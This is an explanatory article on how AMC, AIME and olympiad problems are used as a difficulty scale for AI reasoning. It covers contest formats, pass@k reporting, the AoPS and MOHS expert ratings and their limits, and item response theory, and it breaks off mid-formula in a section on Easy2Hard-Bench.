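# Competition Mathematics as a Difficulty Scale for AI Reasoning: AMC, AIME and Olympiad Problems

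## The contests and why AI systems are tested on them

Mathematics competitions for school students consist of problems that need little beyond school mathematics but cannot be solved by a standard method. The best-known competitions in the United States form a sequence. Students start with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). High scorers go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the best of those to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and six students a year to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where they compete against teams from over a hundred other countries. AI developers and researchers use this sequence to measure how well their systems reason, and it has become common to describe a model by the hardest contest it can manage.

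### From the AMC to the IMO

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs all the American contests in the sequence. Its AMC programme dates from 1950 and now has over 300,000 students, by the MAA's count. Most of the formats below come from an MAA hosting guide (2025) and the IMO's *Regulations* (2025). The last column is calculated by simple division and is perhaps the quickest way to see how the work changes from one contest to the next.

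| Contest | Problems and time | Form of answer | Top score | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 | 25 in 40 minutes | Multiple choice | 25 | About 1.5 minutes |
| AMC 10 and AMC 12 | 25 in 75 minutes | Multiple choice | 150 | 3 minutes |
| AIME | 15 in 3 hours | Whole number from 0 to 999 | 15 | 12 minutes |
| USAJMO and USAMO | 6 over two days, 4.5 hours a day | Written proof | 42 | 90 minutes |
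| IMO | 6 over two days, 4.5 hours a day | Written proof | 42 | 90 minutes |

The number in each AMC's name is the highest school grade that may enter. The AMC 8 covers middle-school topics such as counting, proportion and elementary geometry, and no score on it qualifies a student for the AIME. The AMC 10 leaves out trigonometry and advanced algebra, while the AMC 12 covers the whole high school curriculum except calculus. The medium-hard questions on the AMC 10 usually reappear as medium-easy ones on the AMC 12.

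On both papers, a right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. The *AMC 10* page on the wiki of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an American company and online community for contest mathematics, describes this scheme as a penalty on guessing. Each question has five options, so a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average, slightly less than the 1.5 for a blank.

Until the 2025–26 school year, the MAA invited students to the AIME by rank, taking at least the top 2.5% on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12. For 2026–27 it has switched to fixed scores, which the test-preparation company Achievable lists as 100 on the AMC 10 and 85 on the AMC 12. A student who answers every question therefore needs 17 of 25 right on the AMC 10 or 15 of 25 on the AMC 12. The number of AIME entrants will now vary with the difficulty of the year's paper, as the cutoff did under the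 old rule.

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds one time in a thousand. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no partial credit. The problems get harder as the exam goes on. According to the AoPS Wiki's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* page, the first few are about as hard as AMC 12 questions and the last ones are extremely difficult by comparison. The MAA sets two versions each year, the AIME I and the AIME II. A student may sit only one, but people who test AI models usually run both, so AI results on "the AIME" often cover 30 problems rather than 15.

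Entry to the USAMO depends on a combined index. In the 2025–26 cycle the MAA calculated it as:

USAMO index = AMC 12 score + 20 × AIME score

A student with 20 right and 5 wrong answers on the AMC 12 (120 points) and 11 right answers on the AIME has an index of 120 + 20 × 11 = 340. A second student with 23 right and 2 wrong on the AMC 12 (138 points) but only 10 right on the AIME has an index of 138 + 20 × 10 = 338. The second student ranks just behind because one extra AIME problem is worth more than three extra AMC problems. The AIME multiplier was raised to 20 only recently. The formula in the MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025) multiplied the AIME score by 10, which would have put the second student ahead, 238 to 230.

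Students who qualified through the AMC 10 are ranked by a parallel index, which uses their AMC 10 score in place of the AMC 12 score, for entry to the somewhat easier USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad (USAJMO). Students who qualify for both olympiads take the USAMO. The MAA reported about 600 invitations to the two olympiads for 2026, and its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) puts this at roughly the top 11% of AIME participants.

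The AMC and AIME consist of final-answer problems, for which only the answer counts, while the olympiads consist of proof problems, for which contestants write a complete argument that graders score out of 7 points. About 60 of the strongest olympiad contestants then attend a summer training camp, the Mathematical Olympiad Program, where, according to the MAA, they begin the series of tests that determines the six members of the American IMO team.

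The IMO began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws more than 110. Each country sends up to six contestants under the age of 20, normally chosen through a national olympiad, so the American sequence is one of many routes to the IMO. Participating countries also propose the problems, which the regulations require to be new and unused in any other competition. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the Jury, made up of the team leaders, chooses six. The IMO gives the planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, as problems 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Each day is meant to start with its easiest problem and end with its hardest, with the second day slightly harder than the first.

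To mark the scripts, the host country provides a group of coordinators from all over the world. They and the team's own leaders assess each script independently, using a marking scheme approved by the Jury, and then agree on a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Partial progress can earn partial credit. In a typical year, only a few of the more than 600 contestants score the full 42 points, and in some years one or none does. About half of the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The gold cutoff, the lowest score that earns gold, therefore depends on how that year's contestants did.

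### Why developers took up the contests

For several years, developers had reported results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a larger set of problems from past high school contests. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it used the AIME instead. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, published by OpenAI, explained that recent models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that the two tests no longer distinguished between them.

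A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A saturated test can still identify a weak model, but it cannot rank the strong ones or measure further progress. A sequence of contests is attractive because when one level saturates, there is a harder one already written, with a reputation that people outside AI recognise.

Much of the later evidence on contests comes from MathArena, a public platform where researchers at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT test AI models on mathematics problems and publish the scores and the models' full solutions. It started in 2025 with newly held contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform has since replaced them with problems from recent research papers because the models had improved so much.

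The project's founding paper, *MathArena* (2025), argues for using contests mainly because they supply new problems. Competitions recur every year and their organisers vet the problems for originality, so researchers who run existing models on a new contest as soon as it appears can be fairly confident that the models have not seen the problems before. They can't be as confident with a fixed collection that has been online for a while. Contests are also cheap to use. The MathArena team ran 30 models on five contests for about $2,000 in query fees, excluding the cost of developing the system. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions across dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

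AIME answers are also easy to mark because they are all whole numbers, which a program can compare with the answer key. Other final-answer contests allow fractions, radicals or lists. For those, the MathArena team wrote software to recognise equivalent forms of the same answer, had a language model check the result separately, and reviewed the disagreements by hand. On a test of 15 or 30 problems, a single misread answer visibly changes the score. Proofs can't be marked against an answer key, so for the 2025 USAMO the team had to have two people grade each solution independently. It also had to write its own marking scheme, since competitions typically do not publish theirs.

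Contests also provide human results for comparison. The makers of most AI benchmarks have to recruit people to take them, often in small numbers and with little incentive to try hard. Thousands of motivated students take the AIME under exam conditions. *MathArena* reports that the top 1% of participants in 2025 scored 84.4%, or a little under 13 problems out of 15, and those participants had already qualified through the AMC. Developers can compare a model's score with such results without running a human study.

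The AIME and similar papers are easier to mark, while the olympiads leave models more room for improvement. The MathArena team left out the AMC and dropped another popular school contest, the Kangaroo, after a trial showed that models had saturated it.

### How developers report a model's results

Unlike a student, who sits a contest once, a model can attempt the same problem any number of times. Its output involves some randomness, so it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Reports therefore need to specify which attempts count.

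The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt. Researchers estimate it by running the model several times and averaging the results. The *MathArena* protocol, for instance, uses four runs per problem, so a model that solves a problem in one of the four runs scores 25% on it. Its score on the whole contest is the average over all the problems.

pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

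pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the result can be far above p. Consider two imaginary models that both have a pass@1 of 50% on some contest. The first always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@4 is still 50%. The second has an even chance on every problem, and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A table of pass@1 scores would show the two as equals, although one has a hard limit to what it can solve and the other is merely unreliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, drew this distinction for OpenAI's GPT-5. On fairly hard contest problems the model's accuracy was somewhat above 67%, but it solved every one of them at least once in four tries, and Epoch AI accordingly put the remaining gap down to reliability.

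Some developers report a third figure, a majority vote. OpenAI gave o1's results both as pass@1 and as the consensus of 64 samples, meaning the answer that came up most often. A majority vote produces a single answer that could be submitted without the answer key, whereas pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, and someone still has to work out which one.

### The inference from contest to ability

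Epoch AI's chart shows how people use the contests. It places AIME, USAMO and IMO problems on a single difficulty scale, which Epoch AI built from expert ratings, and plots the accuracy of successive leading models at each level. Readers can then track progress over time and describe each model by the level it has reached. Most statements that a model has reached AIME or olympiad level rely on the same reasoning. Using a model's results to judge how well it reasons requires four assumptions.

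1. **The contests run in order of difficulty for people.** Students find AIME problems harder than AMC problems, USAMO problems harder than AIME problems, and IMO problems harder again.
2. **The order holds for models.** The problems that students find harder are also the ones on which AI systems fail more often.
3. **A score shows how far up the order a model reaches.** From a percentage, a points total or a medal, one can tell which levels of difficulty the model can handle and which it cannot.
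4. **That position is informative about reasoning outside contests.** A model that stands higher on the contest scale will also reason better on other problems, in mathematical research and elsewhere.

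## Expert ratings of contest problems

The usual evidence that the contests increase in difficulty is the judgement of people who know them well. Two sets of ratings are widely used. The AoPS rating, from 1 to 10, covers everything from elementary-school puzzles to the IMO and rates problems in bands, such as AIME problems 4 to 6. The Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS) covers only olympiads and rates each problem separately. Epoch AI merged the two into a single scale for its chart of AI progress. The people who wrote the ratings meant them only to help students find suitable practice problems.

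### The AoPS scale

The AoPS ratings come from the AoPS Wiki page *Competition ratings*, which experienced contestants can correct. The table gives the page's general scale for the American contests and the IMO. "1/4" means problems 1 and 4, the first problems on each day of a two-day olympiad. Likewise, "2/5" means the second problems and "3/6" the third.

| Rating | AMC | AIME | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|
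| 1 | AMC 8 1–10, AMC 10 1–10, easier AMC 12 1–5 | | |
| 1.5 | AMC 8 11–20, harder AMC 10 1–10, AMC 12 1–5 | | |
| 2 | AMC 8 21–25, AMC 10 11–15, AMC 12 5–10 | Easiest 1–3 | |
| 2.5 | Harder AMC 8 21–25, AMC 10 16–20, AMC 12 11–15 | Usual 1–3 | |
| 3 | AMC 10 21–25, AMC 12 15–20 | Hardest 1–3, usual 4–6 | |
| 4 | AMC 12 21–25 | Hardest 4–6, usual 7–10 | |
| 5 | | 11–13 | Easiest USAJMO 1/4 |
| 6 | | 14–15 | Easier USAMO and IMO 1/4, harder USAJMO 1/4 |
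| 7 | | | Easy to medium USAMO and IMO 2/5, most USAJMO 3/6 |
| 8 | | | Harder USAMO and IMO 2/5, easiest 3/6 |
| 9 | | | Average USAMO and IMO 3/6 |
| 9.5 | | | Hard USAMO and IMO 3/6 |
| 10 | | | Historically hard problems |

In a sample problem rated 1, the student counts the integers x for which |x| < 3π. Since 3π is about 9.4, these are the 19 integers from −9 to 9.

In one problem rated 2, someone rolls a die until an odd number comes up, and the student has to find the probability that 2, 4 and 6 have all appeared by then. The first roll is even with probability 1/2. After that, repeats of an even number change nothing, so the next roll that matters is a new even number with probability 2/5, and the one after that with probability 1/4. The answer is 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, and finding it takes one good idea but no advanced mathematics.

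The wiki's sample for rating 7 is problem 1 of the 2015 IMO. In it, a finite set of points in the plane is balanced if, for any two of its points, some other point of the set is equally far from both. Contestants must show, among other things, that balanced sets of every size from 3 upwards exist. The sample for rating 10 is problem 6 of the 2020 IMO, which concerns n points that are all at least 1 apart. Contestants must prove that some line has points on both sides and is at least c·n^(−1/3) from all of them, where c is a fixed positive constant.

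Raters are supposed to treat multiple-choice questions as if they had no options. The options work as hints, so students get more AMC questions right than AIME problems of the same rating. It isn't always clear how to apply this rule. The sample problem for rating 4 is an AMC question in which students have to find the position of the first term of a sequence that is below a certain value. The five options are ranges, from "9 to 26" up to "729 or more", and a rough estimate is enough to choose one. Without the options, students would have to find the exact position, which is a different problem.

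The other rule is to weight problem solving more heavily than technical skill, so an advanced theorem should not by itself raise a rating. The wiki also warns that many ratings are not directly comparable, because contests differ in their rules and time limits.

Further down the page, each contest has its own entry, which doesn't always match the general scale. On the general scale, typical AIME problems 1 to 3 are at 2.5 and only problems 14 and 15 are at 6. In the AIME entry, problems 1 to 5 are at 3 and problems 13 to 15 are at 6. The two versions differ on six of the exam's fifteen problems (1, 2, 3, 6, 10 and 13), never by more than one point. Over the AIME I and II together, this changes the number of problems at level 6 from four to six, so a model's accuracy at that level depends on which version is used.

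A single problem can have two ratings. The sequence question was number 24 on the 2019 AMC 10B and number 22 on the AMC 12B. Its rating should be 3 by its place on the AMC 10 and 4 by its place on the AMC 12. The two contests now share about half their questions, so this must happen every year.

The top of the scale is also unsettled. The page's introduction gives China's team selection test as an example of a 10. A 10 is defined as a problem too long and tedious even for the IMO, yet the sample problem for that level is from the IMO, and the IMO entry lists problems 3 and 6 at 9 to 10. The USAMO entry stops at 9, although the general scale treats the USAMO and the IMO alike.

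Copies of the scale can also differ from the current page. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) and *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) both give the scale to a language model to rate the difficulty of problems. Both copies put AIME problems 10 to 12 at 5 and 13 to 15 at 6, presumably because they come from an older version of the page. An "AoPS 6" is therefore only precise to within about a point, unless the user specifies the version.

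### The MOHS scale

Evan Chen, a coach of the American IMO team, published MOHS in 2019. The name is a pun on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. Ratings rise in steps of 5 from 0 to 60, though few problems get more than 50, as Chen explains in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025). He has rated the IMO and USAMO problems from 2000 onwards, along with several American team selection tests. These are some of the levels:

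| MOHS | Chen's label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sub-IMO | Too easy for the IMO; a strong student in an honours class could often solve it without olympiad training |
| 5 | Very easy | The easiest problem that could appear at the IMO |
| 25 | Medium | Fits comfortably as IMO problem 2 or 5; the lowest rating at which members of top teams might struggle |
| 40 | Hard | Too hard for problem 2 or 5; no country should get full marks on it |
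| 50 | Brutal | The hardest problem an exam can still use; about five students or fewer solve it |
| 60 | Completely unsuitable for exam | A high-school student might solve it eventually, but not in 4.5 hours |

Most of these definitions refer to the IMO and its strongest teams, so "very easy" means very easy for a trained olympiad contestant. Above 50 the criterion changes, and problems are usually rated 55 or 60 because their solutions take too long to work out in an exam. Chen's example of a 60 is a result from an undergraduate research programme with a 15-page proof. He considers Fermat's Last Theorem outside what the scale can rate.

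A problem's difficulty also depends on what the student already knows. Chen therefore lists standard results in a table, with the rating at which he starts to take each one into account. At 0 he assumes that students have at least met modular arithmetic and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. He adds complex numbers in geometry at 10, projective geometry at 15 and quadratic reciprocity at 20. If a problem is very simple for anyone who has met projective geometry and has no simple solution otherwise, Chen would give it 15. A lower rating would be unfair to students who haven't met the subject, and a higher one would be unfair to those who have.

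Chen acknowledges that the table favours well-trained students. Many contestants arrive at the IMO without knowing the inequality he rates 0. However, he assumes that students have not seen more specialised theorems. He rates IMO 2007 problem 6 at 50 on the assumption that the solver does not know the combinatorial nullstellensatz, a theorem about the zeros of polynomials that would make the problem far easier. A solver who has read most of the mathematical literature would know far more theorems than the student Chen assumes.

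Tedious detail raises a MOHS rating. Chen thinks olympiads should reward complete solutions as well as good ideas, so a routine problem full of pitfalls can rate higher than its main idea would suggest. IMO 2012 problem 4, an equation for an unknown function, has no deep trick, but he gives it 15 because the cases are easy to get wrong and take time. He scoffed at IMO 2017 problem 1 when he first solved it, but settled on 5 rather than 0 after making several mistakes while writing out the solution. If a problem has several different solutions, he tends to rate it below the difficulty of any one of them. He also lowers the rating a little for a very short solution, because he expects that someone in a large enough group will stumble on it.

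### Problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 IMO

Chen uses contest results to check his ratings but doesn't let them decide. His main example is the first day of the 2017 IMO. Problem 2 was to find every function f on the real numbers for which

f(f(x)f(y)) + f(x + y) = f(xy)

for all x and y. In problem 3, a hunter chases an invisible rabbit around the plane with an unreliable tracking device, and contestants had to decide whether she can always be within 100 units of it after a billion rounds. The average score out of 7 was 2.304 on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. Chen gives both problems 40.

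One of his reasons is that problem 2 was marked generously. Contestants could earn a point by stating that the zero function and either x − 1 or 1 − x satisfy the equation, and Chen saw many students get 4 or 5 points for work he regarded as hardly a solution. The scores support him. The 615 contestants collected 1,417 points on problem 2, and only 427 came from the 61 perfect scores. Problem 3, by contrast, offered almost no partial credit.

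That accounts for much of the gap between the averages, but it can't explain why 61 contestants had perfect scores on problem 2 and only two on problem 3. Chen thinks students lost time on problem 2, which looked innocent, by trying substitutions that led nowhere. Even those who solved it had little time left for problem 3, which looked frightening. He describes his evidence as anecdotal. The committee that chose the shortlist thought problem 3 was medium-hard, and some team leaders wanted it as problem 5. Chen solved it without paper in a shopping mall, and many students have solved it when he gave it to them on its own. Several of his students think a rating of 40 is too high.

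In *UK IMO team leader's report* (2017), Smith, the British team leader, gave a simpler reason why problem 3 was hard. The mathematics was not demanding, but the idea was very hard to find. The same report includes one case that supports Chen's view. Joe Benton, who got full marks on problem 2, found the right approach to problem 3 but scored 5 because he did not have time to complete the calculation.

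The two explanations are partly compatible, since an idea that is hard to find takes time to find. Chen's students are the best evidence for the rating, but he doesn't report how many tried the problem or how long they took. If he is right, two equally hard problems on the same paper can differ thirtyfold in how many people solve them; otherwise, the rating of at least one is off by a step or more.

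Chen has also changed his mind about a problem's difficulty after seeing contest scores. He solved IMO 2005 problem 1 at once because he had seen a similar problem before, but the solution felt unusual to him. He then looked up the scores and found that students from many top countries had missed it. Since it was the first problem, they could not have lost time on an earlier one, so he could see no explanation except difficulty and rated it 20. The method is sensible, but a rating can depend on whether Chen can think of another plausible explanation for the scores.

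### Chen's reservations

Chen calls the ratings his personal opinion and attaches a mock warranty disclaimer to them. He ends his explanation with "These ratings are a whole lot of nonsense." On *Olympiad Problems and Solutions*, the archive page where he posts the scale, he says he can't repeat the disclaimer enough. He has declined to rate the IMO shortlist or the junior olympiads, partly to keep a supply of good unrated problems and partly because he thinks younger students are more easily discouraged.

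Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, wrote on his blog that he had held the document back for a few months in case it did more harm than good. vEnhance's *MOHS hardness scale* (2019) gives the example of a student who solves a first olympiad problem and then finds that Chen has rated it 0.

The main complaint in a later post, vEnhance's *MOHS was a mistake* (2024), is that students argued endlessly over whether some problem was a 10 or a 30. Chen thinks they did so because their self-image was at stake. Missing an "easy" problem is humiliating, and calling a hard problem easy looks arrogant. He advises students who no longer need help choosing practice problems to stop using the scale.

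How many people will solve a problem in a given exam is a matter of fact, and Chen says in the post that he has often heard students predict it confidently and get it completely wrong. He blames this mostly on their egos and partly on lack of time, since nobody can judge an olympiad problem well without trying it. He thinks the IMO Jury also makes some haphazard choices because it has only a few days for more than 30 problems.

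This doesn't show that Chen's own ratings are wrong. Unlike the students in his story, he tries the problems and looks at the results. But he can misjudge difficulty too. The post mentions a team selection problem from 2016 on which students scored lower than he had expected.

In *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)*, Mathandski (2025) compared personal ratings with Chen's on the same scale. Mathandski's ratings averaged 4.5 points lower than Chen's for solved problems, and 6.7 points higher for problems that Mathandski had tried to rate but could not solve. These averages differ by more than two steps of the scale. Part of this difference must come from selection, since people tend to solve the problems that suit them. Mathandski had also studied Chen's ratings beforehand, so two raters working independently might differ by more.

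Analysts use MOHS anyway, mostly because they have no better scale. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) acknowledges that the ratings are subjective but relies on them because Chen is highly respected in the olympiad world.

### What the ratings imply about the order

Chen's ratings can at least be used to check whether the problems get harder within each day, as the IMO intends. Comparing each problem with the next one on the same day gives four comparisons a year, or 100 for the 25 IMOs from 2000 to 2024. Chen rates the later problem harder in 90 of these, equal in five and easier in five. The agreement is somewhat inflated, because he knew each problem's position and defines many of his levels by position.

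The order is much less reliable across years. Chen's ratings for problem 2 range from 5 in 2000 to 45 in 2011 and 2021, while the AoPS entry for the IMO rates problems 2 and 5 at 7 to 8 in every year. Using the AoPS rating of a band as the difficulty of a particular problem ignores this variation.

The USAMO and the IMO also differ less in difficulty than their reputations suggest. Exactly half of the IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 have a MOHS rating of 25 or more, as do 74 of the 156 USAMO problems (47%) from 2000 to 2025. The IMO has a larger share of very hard problems, with 22% rated 40 or above compared with 16% for the USAMO. On the AoPS scale, the two contests share nearly all their difficulty bands, and the last two AIME problems are rated as hard as the easier opening problems of both. Each contest in the sequence is generally harder than the one before, but the last problems of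 one are often harder than the first problems of the next.

Eight of the sample problems on the AoPS page also appear in Chen's tables, so it is possible to compare the scales directly:

| Problem | AoPS rating | MOHS rating |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2021, problem 1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| IMO 2015, problem 1 | 7 | 15 |
| USAMO 2014, problem 2 | 7.5 | 25 |
| IMO 2014, problem 5 | 8 | 30 |
| IMO 2019, problem 6 | 8.5 | 35 |
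| IMO 2022, problem 3 | 9 | 40 |
| IMO 2018, problem 3 | 9.5 | 40 |
| IMO 2020, problem 6 | 10 | 50 |

The order is the same apart from one tie, which is good agreement. However, whoever chose these problems picked them as clear examples of their levels and may have known Chen's ratings.

### Whether the steps are equal

*Omni-MATH* (2024), a collection of olympiad-level problems for testing models, assigns AoPS ratings to individual problems as difficulty scores, with increments as small as 0.25. Averages and trend lines calculated from these scores are meaningful only if the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

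The mineral scale behind Chen's pun shows why equal steps in a rating may not reflect equal differences in what is rated. One mineral ranks above another if it can scratch it. When measured with an instrument, topaz (8 on the scale) has a hardness of about 200, corundum (9) about 400 and diamond (10) about 1,500, so the last step is more than five times as large as the one before. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, used mineral hardness as a classic example of an ordinal scale, one that gives only an order. An interval scale, which has equal steps, also requires a procedure for establishing that two differences are equal. Thermometer makers, for instance, mark equal steps of temperature by equal expansions of a fluid.

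An ordinal scale works just as well after any relabelling that keeps the order, but relabelling can change how averages compare. Chen's ratings for the six problems of the 2005 IMO were 20, 10, 30, 10, 25 and 35. For 2025 they were 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Both sets add up to 130, so both average 21.7 and the papers look equally hard. If the label for a "brutal" problem were 80 instead of 50, with the levels above it moved up to match, the order of the problems would be unchanged but the 2025 average would rise to 26.7. With a label of 46, it would fall to 21.0, and 2025 would become the easier year. Medians are safer to compare. The middle two ratings were 20 and 25 in 2005 and 15 and 20 in 2025, so the typical problem was harder in 2005 under any labels that keep the order.

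Stevens allowed averages of ordinal data because they often give useful results, but he pointed out that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Statisticians have objected even to his milder restrictions. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the right method depends on the question and that supposedly forbidden statistics have often worked well in practice. On that view, averaging MOHS ratings to predict, for example, how many points contestants will score is fine if somebody checks the predictions. But a claim that AI progressed as much between levels 3 and 4 as between levels 8 and 9 still needs evidence that the steps are equal, because it is a claim about their size.

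The comparison of the two scales shows only that they have similar spacing at the olympiad end. On the eight shared problems, a straight line from the lowest pair of ratings to the highest comes within 5 MOHS points of every problem in between. The ratings would still line up if both sets of raters stretched the top of the range in the same way. There is no similar comparison for the lower half of the AoPS scale, which MOHS does not cover.

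Equal steps would need a definition that doesn't depend on the raters' judgment. Each step could, for example, cut the odds of success by the same factor for a student of fixed ability, which is roughly how statistical estimates from contest results work. Neither the AoPS rules nor Chen's rubric includes such a definition, and raw counts of solvers can't simply replace it. Chen rated three problems from the 2017 IMO at 40, and they had 61, 2 and 14 perfect scores.

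## Difficulty estimated from results, and the labels in datasets

Contest results can measure difficulty without relying on expert opinion. For many AMC papers, the MAA has published the percentage of students who chose each answer, and these figures show differences in difficulty within a single AoPS band. The first ten questions of the AMC 8, for example, are all at the lowest AoPS level. On the 2010 paper, according to the MAA, 94% of the 153,211 students got question 1 right, 74% question 6 and only 23% question 8. Question 11 comes later but was easier than question 8, with 61% getting it right.

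Within one paper, the solve rate is a reasonable guide to which problems were harder. Between papers it can be badly misleading.

### Why solve rates depend on the contest

Suppose 1,000 students take an AMC paper and ten of them later qualify for the USAMO. Eight of those ten solve a particular problem, as do 120 of the next 240 students and 72 of the other 750. In total, 200 of the 1,000 students solve it, a solve rate of 20%. If only the ten future qualifiers had taken the paper, the solve rate would have been 80%.

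Now suppose the same ten students try another problem and five of them solve it. Its 50% solve rate makes it look easier than the AMC problem, which had a 20% solve rate, although the students who tried both found it harder.

Even a contest with no qualifying round has a selected group of entrants. In MAA's *Grand Statistics 2011 AMC 10 A Results*, the average score was 70.5 for tenth-graders and 62.4 for ninth-graders, but 81.3 for the 5,018 students in grade 8 or below. Presumably most eighth-graders who enter a contest meant for older students are very good at mathematics. If more schools entered whole classes, solve rates would fall even if the problems were equally hard, so comparisons between years of the same contest are not entirely reliable either.

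Multiple choice adds another complication because students can guess. On question 8 of the 2010 AMC 8, four of the five options each attracted between 21% and 24% of students, and one of the wrong options was more popular than the right one. Most of the students who got it right were probably guessing. Students are more cautious on the AMC 10 and AMC 12, where a blank earns 1.5 points. On one of the 2011 papers, MAA figures show that 76% left question 25 blank and 6.5% got it right. Although that 6.5% is lower than the percentage who got the AMC 8 question right, it may well include more people who had actually solved the problem.

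### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models, long used in educational testing, that jointly estimate the difficulty of problems and the ability of the people who attempt them. The simplest version, also called the Rasch model, has one parameter per problem.

It can be derived from an assumption about odds. If a student solves a problem with probability p, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Give each student a strength S and each problem a hardness H, and assume that the odds are S/H. A problem that is twice as hard then halves the odds for everyone. Taking logarithms, with ability = ln S and difficulty = ln H, gives

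ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

and solving for p gives the usual form of the model:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the student has an even chance. For two students and three problems, the model gives these probabilities:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with ability 0 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Student with ability 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

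Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of solving a problem by the same factor, about 2.7, for every student and at every point on the scale. Neither the AoPS ratings nor MOHS can guarantee equal steps like this. The steps are not equal in percentage points, though. Going from difficulty 2 to difficulty 4 lowers the stronger student's chance of solving a problem by 38 points and the weaker student's by only 10.

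The model also gives a fairer comparison of the two problems in the earlier example. The odds of solving the AMC problem were 1 to 4 among all the students and 4 to 1 among the future USAMO qualifiers. If each group is treated as a single typical student, the qualifiers' odds are 16 times as high, so their ability is greater by ln 16, or about 2.8 units. Half of the qualifiers solved the other problem, so their odds were 1 to 1. Among all AMC students the odds would be about 1 to 16, a solve rate of roughly 6%, compared with 20% for the AMC problem.

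Treating a group as one typical student is an approximation. Suppose half of a group has ability 2 and the other half −2. On a problem of difficulty 2, the solve rate is the average of 50% and 2%, or 26%. A single student with the group's average ability, 0, would have a 12% chance. A more varied group's solve rate falls more slowly as problems get harder.

With the answers of individual students, there is no need to assume anything about the group. Consider only the students who solved exactly one of two problems, A and B. For a student of any ability, the odds that the solved problem was A are

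exp(ability − difficulty of A)/exp(ability − difficulty of B) = exp(difficulty of B − difficulty of A)

and the ability cancels. If 880 of 1,000 such students solved A and 120 solved B, then B is harder by ln(880/120), which is about 2 units. A group of beginners and a group of olympiad medallists should give the same figure, apart from random error. In practice, software fits all the abilities and difficulties together, looking for the values that best explain the whole table of right and wrong answers. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this with thousands of language models in place of students.

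The cancellation works only if the model's strong assumptions hold. Every problem must separate strong students from weak ones equally sharply, and no problem can favor particular groups of students. A geometry problem that is easy for everyone trained in one country and hard for everyone else violates the second assumption. More elaborate versions of IRT give each problem a second parameter for how sharply it separates students, but they need more data.

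### Putting two contests on one scale

IRT estimates have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If one analyst fits the model to AMC 10 results and another to AMC 12 results, each will get a sensible order of problems, but a difficulty of 1 may not mean the same thing on both scales.

The questions that the AMC 10 and AMC 12 share can connect the two scales. Suppose that 30% of AMC 10 students and 50% of AMC 12 students solve a shared question. The odds are 3 to 7 and 1 to 1, so the AMC 12 group is stronger by ln(7/3), or 0.85 units. On another shared question, the solve rates are 10% and 20%. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so the difference in ability is ln(9/4), or 0.81 units, even though the gap in percentage points is half as large. The two estimates are close, and an analyst could use their average of 0.83.

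Questions that appear on only one exam can then be placed on the common scale. If 20% of AMC 12 students solve a question that is not on the AMC 10, the estimated gap implies that about 10% of AMC 10 students would have solved it.

The shared questions can also be used to check whether a single number describes the difference between the groups. It would not if the algebra questions gave a gap of 0.4 and the counting questions a gap of 1.3. A question's position on the test is more likely to cause problems than its topic. The shared questions tend to come later on the AMC 10 than on the AMC 12, so AMC 10 students have less time left for them, and part of the difference in solve rates is then unrelated to ability.

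The AMC and the AIME share no questions, but everyone at the AIME has taken an AMC paper a few months earlier. With each student's answers to both, the MAA could link the two exams in the same way. Tables of percentages are not enough because they don't show which students got which problems right. The USAMO would also need a version of the model that can handle scores from 0 to 7.

### Easy2Hard-Bench

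*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test sets for language models, includes difficulty ratings for 3,975 competition problems, based on official contest results. The problems come from the AMC 8, AMC 10, AMC 12, AIME and the two yearly Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournaments (HMMT), whose February edition reaches olympiad difficulty. The AMC and AIME solve rates come from official MAA reports, and the HMMT rates are calculated from published scores.

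They used the one-parameter model with an allowance for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

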